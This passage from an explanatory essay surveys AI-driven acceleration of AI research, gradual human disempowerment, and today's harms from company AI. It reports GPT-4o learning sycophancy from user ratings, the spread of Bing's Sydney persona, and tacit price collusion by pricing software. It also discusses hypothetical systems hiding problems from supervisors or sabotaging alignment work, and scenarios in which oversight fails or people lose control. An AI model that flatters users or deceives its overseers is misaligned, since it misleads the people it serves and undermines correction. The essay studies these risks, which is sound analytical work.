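The closest outside look at this loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let it see internal data and interview staff. As summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's AI had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

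METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, because it said the evidence could help competitors. Even the people who saw the redacted evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Whether the acceleration compounds matters so much because the same speedup does not always lead to an explosion in the model. Progress that is 1.7 times as fast could come from 2.4 times as much effective research effort with a = 0.6, or from 4.6 times as much with a = 0.35. Either could be a one-time jump when a company first gives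 much of its research to AI, but only the case with a = 0.6 leads to an explosion. Telling the two apart would require seeing whether the pace keeps rising as the AI improves.

Google reached a different result. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some components of that work, but that people remained involved.

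A company can automate parts of its research without making the whole noticeably faster. If problems get harder while AI does more of the work, the two effects can cancel out and leave progress steady. Other steps can also hold up the work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but it expected a smaller increase in overall progress because research has many potential bottlenecks. Many people at OpenAI still had the impression that AI agents were meaningfully speeding up their research.

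Anthropic's figures on code support the same conclusion. Its *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, considered what happens when other work is a strict bottleneck. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time on tasks other than coding, and each useful piece of code still requires as much time on those tasks. Even if coding became instant, useful output could only double. It could rise eightfold only if the other tasks had taken no more than an eighth of engineers' time. So either the bottleneck isn't that strict or much of the extra code has little value.

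### What can the AI researchers do?

METR also tracks a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was around an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

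The trend is more reliable than the exact number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

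AI does worse on the work that companies actually give it than on benchmarks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, without human help, complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. So they succeed about half the time on tasks roughly a tenth as long as METR's longest horizon. They also fail about three-quarters of complex programming tasks in inference (running trained models). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at an 80% success rate, and finds that horizons estimated from METR's trend are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. Some real tasks may be impossible for anyone, which would exaggerate the gap, and Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies. But gaps this large are a good reason not to treat benchmark hours as hours of real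 research.

One reason is that companies train AI most effectively on problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that progress in other skills may not have sped up as much. Research also depends on judgement about what is worth trying. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

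The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to use where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction. That is one of the jobs that might keep people essential to the loop.

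### Which unit improves itself?

At present, the thing that improves itself is mostly the company. When a trained model does research, it helps the company train a successor, using chips the company bought and data it collected, but the model itself doesn't usually get smarter. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the aim, set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

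One way to identify what is improving itself is to imagine the company without its AI or without its researchers. METR estimates that Anthropic would still make progress without AI, though considerably more slowly. Without any researchers, its AI would have nobody to set its aims or catch its mistakes, and current evidence suggests the work would soon go wrong. So Benthall was right that the self-improving thing could be an organisation that includes its computers. Muehlhauser was also right that the improvement would come from the computers, which have improved far faster than the staff.

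The balance could shift quickly if progress depends mainly on ideas. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. He disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train; public estimates have typically been too high. An AI that finds better algorithms can improve its successors without waiting for a new data centre. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Human and AI researchers need it to test their ideas, and they depend on a company to pay for it.

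### When would people stop mattering?

Lifland and colleagues define one possible turning point, the "superhuman AI researcher", as the point when a company would rather keep its AI and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They expect this in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Their earlier forecasts were badly off, since even the most aggressive one gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November 2026. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028.

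A company that reached this point might still gain a lot from keeping its people. The definition compares AI alone with people alone, and a mixed team could be better than either. People could also still limit the pace of research. If a tenth of the work has to go through them at the old speed, research can't become more than ten times as fast, however fast the AI is. If only a hundredth does, the limit is a hundred times. Competition would give companies a reason to keep cutting that share.

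Affecting the speed of research is different from controlling it. A manager who approves every experiment without understanding any of them slows the work but doesn't direct it, while someone who contributes nothing to the research still has control if they can reliably halt a training run. Kaplan was concerned with control when he wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

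A company can't show that its people are still in control just by reporting how much work they do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing separate measures of the share of research that AI performs and how well people oversee the company's AI agents. AI's share could approach 100% while people remained able to stop the work. If oversight weakened at the same time, a company would no longer be restrained by staff who can refuse to do the work, and its legal owners might have no practical way to redirect the research.

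## Could automated companies take control without any machine rebelling?

A company that can't redirect its own AI has lost control of one business. Some researchers think people could gradually lose control of whole economies and governments, even if every AI system did more or less what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how this could happen.

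### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues think economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people put deliberate pressure on them by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. But they think the larger reason is that institutions can't work without people. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and the share of GDP that pays for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. Shoppers can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and the shoppers have money because they work too. This dependence on people is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a modern economy without it.

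AI could weaken this dependence in four steps:

1. AI becomes able to do most jobs more cheaply than people. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions fall behind companies that don't, so even reluctant managers replace their staff.
2. Less of the economy's income goes to wages. Unless governments redistribute the gains, households have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what households want.
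3. Governments collect more tax from AI profits and less from workers. They can also automate the police, the army and the civil service, whose members could once refuse orders.
4. Companies and governments that don't need people can neglect them at little cost. People may still have votes and shares, but they no longer have any work or taxes to withhold.

Automated companies could take control without anyone planning it or any AI wanting power, but the argument depends on AI being able to do nearly everything. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved to other work. This time AI would have to be better at the other work too. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has automated everything, so they might give little warning.

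The closest existing parallel to the third step is the rentier state, a country whose government lives on income such as oil revenue. Such a government can buy the loyalty of elites and the army without taxing everyone else, so it has less need to listen to its citizens. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one as it grew rich, which suggests that established institutions can survive when citizens lose one source of leverage. But even oil states need people as soldiers and clerks, so they can't show what happens when a government needs hardly anyone.

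Culture depends on people in a different way, because ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can create, spread and consume ideas, that limit no longer applies. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example, which has so far done little harm. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile personality that called itself Sydney. News stories about Sydney entered the training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

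### Why checks and balances might fail

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between markets, governments and public opinion can spread a problem from one to another. The same connections might also help correct it, since governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments. But the tobacco industry used its money to influence both public policy and public attitudes for decades. Companies that profit from replacing workers could likewise spend some of the profit lobbying for rules that let them replace more.

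Solving one problem can also create another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, this makes up for lost wages, but citizens now depend on a government that doesn't depend on them. If voters instead give the state more power over AI-made culture, they let it influence what they will want at the next election.

These examples prove that checks can fail, but not that they will. Governments eventually restricted tobacco, and smoking fell sharply in many rich countries. But this took decades, and the officials who imposed the restrictions worked for governments that needed healthy workers and taxpayers.

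### Companies that sell to one another

Scott Alexander described this idea in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), before it had its current name. He imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its batteries help a mother drive her child to soccer practice. In his thought experiment, machines then replace the inventor, the workers and the chief executive, and an automated investment fund replaces the shareholders. Finally, the company sells its batteries only for trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Each change could be profitable, but the company ends up serving no human purpose. Alexander didn't expect this future, because he thought superintelligence would probably arrive suddenly in a laboratory first.

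Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was more concerned with proxy objectives. The first part of his *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a society that gets better and better at reaching goals it can measure. Police reduce the number of complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers only manipulate them into thinking they have. People correct the measures for a while, until the system becomes too complicated to understand. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Christiano presented this as a result of failing to align AI, so it doesn't show that well-aligned AI would have the same result.

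Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) blames competition. In his story, software takes over management, and automated companies in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, forming what he calls the "production web". Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it. Courts find no harm, because consumers are getting cheap goods. The companies eventually use up resources that people need but machines don't, including farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

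Critch told the story three times with the same ending. Managers are automated first in one version and engineers first in another, and in the third, banks keep up by automating themselves. He concluded that fixing or shutting down a single company might not help, because competition would push others into its place. But he chose the endings himself, so the stories illustrate his claim without testing it.

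### A two-sector example

Some arithmetic shows how such companies could dominate an economy without making anyone poorer. Suppose that companies serving people, either directly or through a chain of customers, produce 95% of output and grow 3% a year. Companies that sell only to other automated companies produce the remaining 5% and grow 20% a year. If total output starts at 100, the second group catches up after t years, where

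95 × 1.03^t = 5 × 1.20^t, so t = ln(19) / ln(1.20/1.03) ≈ 19.3.

| Year | Output of companies serving people | Output of companies serving only automated companies | Second group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 128 | 31 | 20% |
| 20 | 172 | 192 | 53% |
| 30 | 231 | 1,187 | 84% |
| 40 | 310 | 7,349 | 96% |

After 40 years, companies serving people produce more than three times as much as they did at the start, although their share has fallen to 4%. Unless the population has tripled too, people are richer on average. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people keep their wealth but lose influence over the economy's direction. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs.

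Relative disempowerment could become absolute if both groups of companies need the same scarce resource. Suppose the supply of electricity grows 5% a year and each group gets a share equal to its share of output. The companies serving people would then have 32% more electricity after 20 years than at the start, but 70% less after 40. To keep growing at 3% a year over those 40 years, they would need to produce about eleven times as much per unit of electricity as they did at the start.

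The growth rates are assumptions, and the example can't show why companies without human customers would grow so fast for so long. It also doesn't specify who owns them. If people own these companies and can redirect their output whenever they like, the companies' size represents their owners' savings, and people haven't lost control.

### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

Small changes could end with people losing control of a prosperous economy, but Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, is more worried that they could end in collapse. She contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause extinction or permanent ruin. On the decisive hypothesis, the cause is one abrupt event, usually brought about by a superintelligence such as the paperclip maximiser. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from many AI systems weaken society until a shock causes a collapse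 from which it can't recover.

She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of news, and countries, too busy with their own crises to cooperate, drift into war.

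Kasirzadeh draws the distinction mainly because researchers usually study social harms and existential risks separately, so nobody is watching how the harms combine. Climate change builds up in this way, from greenhouse gas emissions that hardly matter individually. She also argues that economies, governments and armies are so closely connected that trouble in one can spread to the others.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread fast, but the world economy recovered, so it gives little reason to think a collapse would be permanent.

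### People would still own the companies

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) has the most detailed criticism of Kulveit and colleagues. Davidson agrees that people may stop earning wages, but argues that if AI systems earn nothing, all the income goes to the companies' human owners. Even if AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax more than half of those wages and give the money to people. He concludes that the argument points to extreme concentration of power among a few people rather than to everyone losing it. He guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

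This is a good reply to the claim that everyone would lose control, but people who own almost nothing could still lose it. Most of humanity could lose the ability to reach its goals while a few thousand owners kept theirs.

Owners might also keep their shares but lose control, like Christiano's misled investors. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the entrepreneurs were people too, so the example is better evidence that power can move between groups of people than that humanity as a whole can lose it.

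Competition will push owners aside only if keeping them slows a company's growth substantially. Suppose two automated companies start at the same size and each could grow 20% a year. If one pays its owners 1% of its value every year and so grows 19%, it will be half the size of its rival after about 83 years. If it instead waits for people to approve its decisions, and this slows its growth to 15%, it will be half the size after only 16 years. Even fierce competition may therefore give companies little reason to stop supporting people, but a much stronger reason to stop letting people supervise them.

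### People would still vote

People who lost their jobs would still have a vote, and a majority with no wages would have a strong reason to tax the companies' owners. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less. Politicians might rely on AI to draft laws and even to find out what the law is, and an automated security service could stop protests before they began. Davidson accepts that governments could lose their reason to serve ordinary citizens, but he doubts that leaders would lose power as long as their AI was well aligned.

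Voters have the leverage to demand a lasting share in automated companies while companies and governments still need workers. Alexander suggested that governments or charities might give every citizen a few shares. Winning a right to shares would be much harder after that leverage was gone, and a government that no longer needed its citizens might also find it easier to take the right away.

### Honest AI would warn them

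If developers solve alignment, the people in charge will have truthful assistants cleverer than any human adviser. Davidson argues that these assistants would warn them of the danger, and that the few dozen people who run the leading companies and governments could then agree to stop it. They would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. The danger would also grow slowly, so people could study it as it appeared. He adds that handing decisions to aligned AI might be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

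Mowshowitz disagrees. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he calls gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome even if developers align AI with its users, because people would voluntarily give it more and more power. A warning from an AI would also be of limited use to a company that would lose its business if it alone acted on it. The AI could explain the danger accurately and still follow the board's instructions to continue.

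Davidson also tried to build the most convincing case against his own position. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms selling AI products. In his scenario, customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down the risks, so companies put less and less effort into honesty. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, and those who refuse to use such assistants fall behind. He found this case more persuasive than he had expected. The scenario requires AI that isn't fully honest, but not AI that seeks power.

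He still doubted that AI would stay half-aligned for long, because companies would set millions of AI systems to work on the problem. Those systems would either make AI more trustworthy or be untrustworthy enough to sabotage the work, in which case the danger would be the familiar one of a machine turning against people. The case for gradual disempowerment is therefore weak if AI is truly honest with its users, but more plausible if AI is only as honest as its customers want it to be.

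### Demand ends with people

In an objection to his own scenario, Alexander argued that the first companies had to sell to people, and later ones sold to people or to companies that did. By his argument, nobody has a reason to pay for an economy that serves no one, and any AI system with preferences of its own would influence the economy only in proportion to the money it held.

Alexander could think of two ways for it to happen by accident. A company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to get steel might trade with each other forever. Or each of a hundred companies between a mine and the final customer might slightly misjudge what the next one wants. If each passed on 99% of what the customer wanted and the errors never cancelled out, only 37% would reach the mine. Two pricing programs once fell into a kind of loop by accident and drove the price of a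 book about fly genetics above $20 million. But that loop only changed a number on a web page, whereas Alexander's would need mines, factories and land.

Economists have reached different conclusions about full automation. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) argues that an economy run by AI should give people what their purchases show they want, and that companies pursuing profit can in principle achieve this. But purchases reflect only the wants of people who have money. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes a model in which AI can make either goods for people or copies of itself. The self-copying machines spread through the economy, and in every stable outcome human consumption falls to zero. The model shows that demand need not ultimately come from people. However, owners would want to stop their machines from multiplying if they could, so this outcome is more likely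 where owners can no longer control what they own.

### People would fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, describe only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, societies slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. But people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as when a rumour of bankruptcy starts a run on a healthy bank. Fear of AI could start mass movements and political conflict long before AI had taken most jobs, and these could slow, reverse or redirect the process.

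Christiano did expect popular movements for reform, but he thought they would be poorly aimed and that any country that slowed down would fall behind. Neither he nor Jedlička can show how such a struggle would end. The outcome matters because, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. A slow decline would give them many chances to prevent the second loss.

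### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of disempowerment in how people already use AI. The study, led by Anthropic researchers, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to believe false things, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

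Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. Milder cases were more common in conversations about personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

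The researchers also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking advice may never return to say so. Classification errors could instead make them too high. Over 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. When severe cases are this rare, even a few false alarms can inflate the total.

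In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the share with at least a moderate risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed. Users also gave conversations with this level of risk a thumbs-up more often than average. This fits Davidson's scenario of customers who reward the wrong kind of assistant, although liking one conversation is different from choosing a dishonest assistant for years.

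The study measured something narrower than the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Someone who loses a job to AI, understands why and responds in line with their own values wouldn't count as disempowered in any of these conversations. To detect the broader loss of influence, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking figures such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI.

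## Do today's harms from company AI lead towards loss of control?

Users sometimes give a thumbs-up to conversations that mislead them, and this matters more when a company trains its models on the ratings. OpenAI did that in April 2025, and its chatbot began to flatter people. Whether harms like this lead towards loss of control depends on their cause. Some come from a system pursuing a proxy objective too well, some from a company's deliberate choice, and some from error.

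### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during training the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

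Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the total scores are

honest: 0.8 − 0.2w
flattering: 0.6 + 0.3w.

The model learns to flatter once w is above 0.4. Two changes that each add 0.25 to w would therefore look harmless when tested separately, but together they would teach the model to flatter.

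OpenAI had no test for flattery before it launched the model. The model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' reaction, and later called this "the wrong call". Users' approval therefore misled OpenAI both in training the model and in deciding to launch it.

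OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The cause was the kind of flaw that people fear in a superintelligence, but the model did nothing to stop OpenAI from replacing it. The episode is also weak evidence of greed, because a thumbs-up measures approval, not revenue or time spent.

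### Social media and chatbots in court

Courts have gone further with social media than with chatbots. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The judge refused a new trial, and both companies have appealed. PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* reports that a New Mexico jury found Meta had made misleading statements and taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience, and that the penalty was $375 million.

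The largest case ended in a settlement in August 2026, a week into a trial in Oakland, when Meta agreed to pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms, which need court approval. They include an independent auditor, an option for teenagers to have a feed not personalised by an algorithm, and a default limit of two hours a day that only a parent can lift.

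Before the settlement, former Meta engineering director Arturo Béjar testified that the company put profit before safety and judged its products by how often and how long people used them. He said Meta earns nothing from people once they "step away from the product" (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Meta says it has long worked to support parents and teenagers.

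Competition also shaped the settlement. The daily limit falls to one hour if other platforms accept similar terms. Meta will withhold 30% of the money unless YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and together pay the same amount. These terms fit the claim that a company hesitates to protect users when it could lose them to rivals as a result, although they also help Meta get its rivals to share the cost.

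The science behind these cases is in dispute. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that experts reject the verdicts' premise, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects. A jury's finding about one woman also can't show how much social media harms teenagers in general.

The chatbot cases are at an earlier stage. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports on a group of lawsuits in San Francisco. The lawyers' motion describes eight of them, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026),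 which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, and alleged that OpenAI designs ChatGPT to maximise engagement.

Courts so far have mostly ruled on whether cases may continue. A federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and himself (*OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, Daily Journal, 2026). In an earlier case against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, a Florida court let claims of negligence and failure to warn proceed. The parties then agreed to settle, according to *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI*. None of these rulings establishes that a chatbot or a company's pursuit of engagement caused a death.

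### Software that raises prices

Pricing software can harm customers even when it works as intended. Such software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, and the economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied its effects. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they looked for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often and react to rivals faster. In the 2020 version of their study, profit margins rose by about 9% at stations that adopted the software and had competitors nearby. Margins didn't rise at adopting stations without local competitors, which suggests that the software weakened competition rather than just helping stations run better.

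The most striking evidence comes from pairs of rival stations. Margins rose by 28% when both stations adopted the software but didn't change when only one did. The increase began about a year after adoption, as one would expect if the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other.

Undercutting a rival is unprofitable if the rival matches the cut quickly enough. Suppose two fuel stations each sell 500 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents, so each earns €50 an hour. If one cuts its margin to 8 cents and sells 900 litres an hour, it earns €72 an hour until its rival matches the cut, and then €40. Over two days, compared with keeping its margin at 10 cents, it gains €288 if the rival responds after 24 hours but loses €448 if the rival responds after one hour. Two pricing programs that react within the hour can therefore keep prices high without communicating. This may be legal, because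 competition law mainly forbids agreements between companies.

In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that the company used private data from competing landlords to help them all charge more. White House economists estimated that this cost tenants in the affected flats an average of $70 a month.

The two sides proposed a settlement in November 2025, before any trial. RealPage agreed to stop recommending rents based on current private data from competing landlords, to train its models on private data only if the data is at least a year old, and to accept a monitor. It paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. Landlords separately agreed to pay tenants more than $140 million. If the allegations were right, the harm came from a business decision to pool data, and people could reverse that decision without solving any problem in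 AI.

### Unfair and mistaken decisions

Companies can also use software to discriminate deliberately. The tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a US government claim that it had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over.

In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It discriminated against Black patients because it used predicted medical costs as a proxy for how ill patients were. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program ranked Black patients as healthier. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program predicted costs well, so checking its predictions against actual costs would not have revealed the problem.

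Other failures are simple mistakes. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his flight, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. Many cases remain open. In May 2025 an American judge let job applicants over 40 join together to sue Workday, whose software screens applications. The judge did not decide whether the software had discriminated against them.

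The causes overlap, but most of these cases have a main one.

| Case | Main cause | What it shares with loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Proxy objective (user approval) | The system learned behaviour its makers didn't want |
| German petrol prices | Proxy objective (profit) | A harmful result that no one had to plan |
| Hospital software | Proxy objective (cost) | The system looked successful by its own measure |
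| Addictive features, as plaintiffs describe them | Company's choice | The company had a reason not to correct the problem |
| RealPage, as the government alleged | Company's choice | Many landlords relied on one system's advice |
| iTutorGroup | Company's choice | Very little, since the software followed instructions |
| Air Canada | Error | Very little, since the airline could correct it |

None of these systems resisted correction. The petrol market came closest to a loss of control. A station that switched off its pricing software might only lose money, and drivers had no way to change how stations set prices, but a government could still step in.

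### The same flaw in a more capable system

Today's harms could be precursors to loss of control if the training flaw behind them becomes more dangerous as AI becomes more capable. In 2022 Anthropic researchers found that training on human feedback made models more likely to repeat users' opinions back to them, and that larger models did this more. Later research on five leading assistants traced the problem partly to the people who rate answers, who sometimes prefer well-written flattery to the truth.

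A system trained to win approval could learn to satisfy its supervisors by hiding problems from them. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because it was crude. If a more capable system misled its supervisors more skilfully, they would keep rewarding it.

However, the flaw doesn't have to grow with capability. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70 to 85% lower than its predecessor on flattery and on encouraging users' delusions. The improvement may partly reflect training against the kinds of flattery developers know how to test for, so it is less reassuring about deception nobody has thought to look for.

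This is the best-supported of the three links, but it mostly describes a cause that today's harms and loss of control share. Developers can learn from a flattering chatbot that their training method can go wrong, but this helps only if they fix the method as well as the product.

### Profits that pay for faster development

Harmful products could also bring loss of control closer by funding more powerful AI. Meta had revenue of $201 billion in 2025, nearly all of it from advertising, and it earns more when people spend more time on its platforms. It spent about $72 billion on capital investments that year, much of it on data centres for AI. If Meta pays the states the full $17 billion in equal instalments over ten years, it will pay $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of its 2025 revenue.

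Nobody has shown how much of Meta's revenue depends on the features that harm people, and the company would still sell a lot of advertising without them. OpenAI has relied heavily on investors, who might pay for development even if flattery earned the company nothing. Petrol stations, landlords and tutoring companies don't build advanced AI, so the link hardly applies to them. Advertising clearly funds AI development, but there is little evidence that preventing these harms would slow that development much.

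### Influence that weakens oversight

Companies can also use their influence to prevent rules meant to keep powerful AI under control. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down completely. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. He said the bill regulated models by size and cost without considering how risky their uses were, so it's hard to know how much the companies' opposition mattered. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law on AI safety.

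Companies sometimes lose in court. Meta and TikTok argued that Section 230, a law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, made them immune from the addiction lawsuits. In August 2026, three appeals judges unanimously rejected this argument (Ars Technica, *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial*, 2026).

This link has some support, but it depends more on companies' wealth than on the harms themselves. Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, a tiny fraction of its revenue. A company with harmless products could easily afford as much and would have the same reason to oppose costly rules on advanced AI.

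### Could people cure these harms and still lose control?

Defenders of the separate-danger view can accept all this evidence and reply that people could fix these harms completely without making superintelligence any safer. Obermeyer and colleagues found that predicting health as well as cost removed 84% of the bias they had measured in the hospital software. Regulators could ban landlords from pooling data and limit how quickly petrol stations change prices. People would still not know how to give a superintelligence the right goals, or how to stop it if it had the wrong ones.

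The reply is convincing about price-fixing and most discrimination, because the fixes are specific to each product. It is weaker for flattery, because a method for training models to tell people unwelcome truths would improve today's chatbots and might also help with much more capable systems. But even if the method made a chatbot perfectly honest, it might not work on a system that understands far more than its supervisors do.

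### Companies as a test of alignment

*The Alignment Problem*, an essay that combines the identity and pathway views, argues that society's ability to align anything is already being tested by corporations, and that society is failing the test. If people can't make human-run companies serve the public good, the essay argues, they have little hope of doing so with far more powerful and alien minds. It also claims that corporate misalignment is driving the development of misaligned AI.

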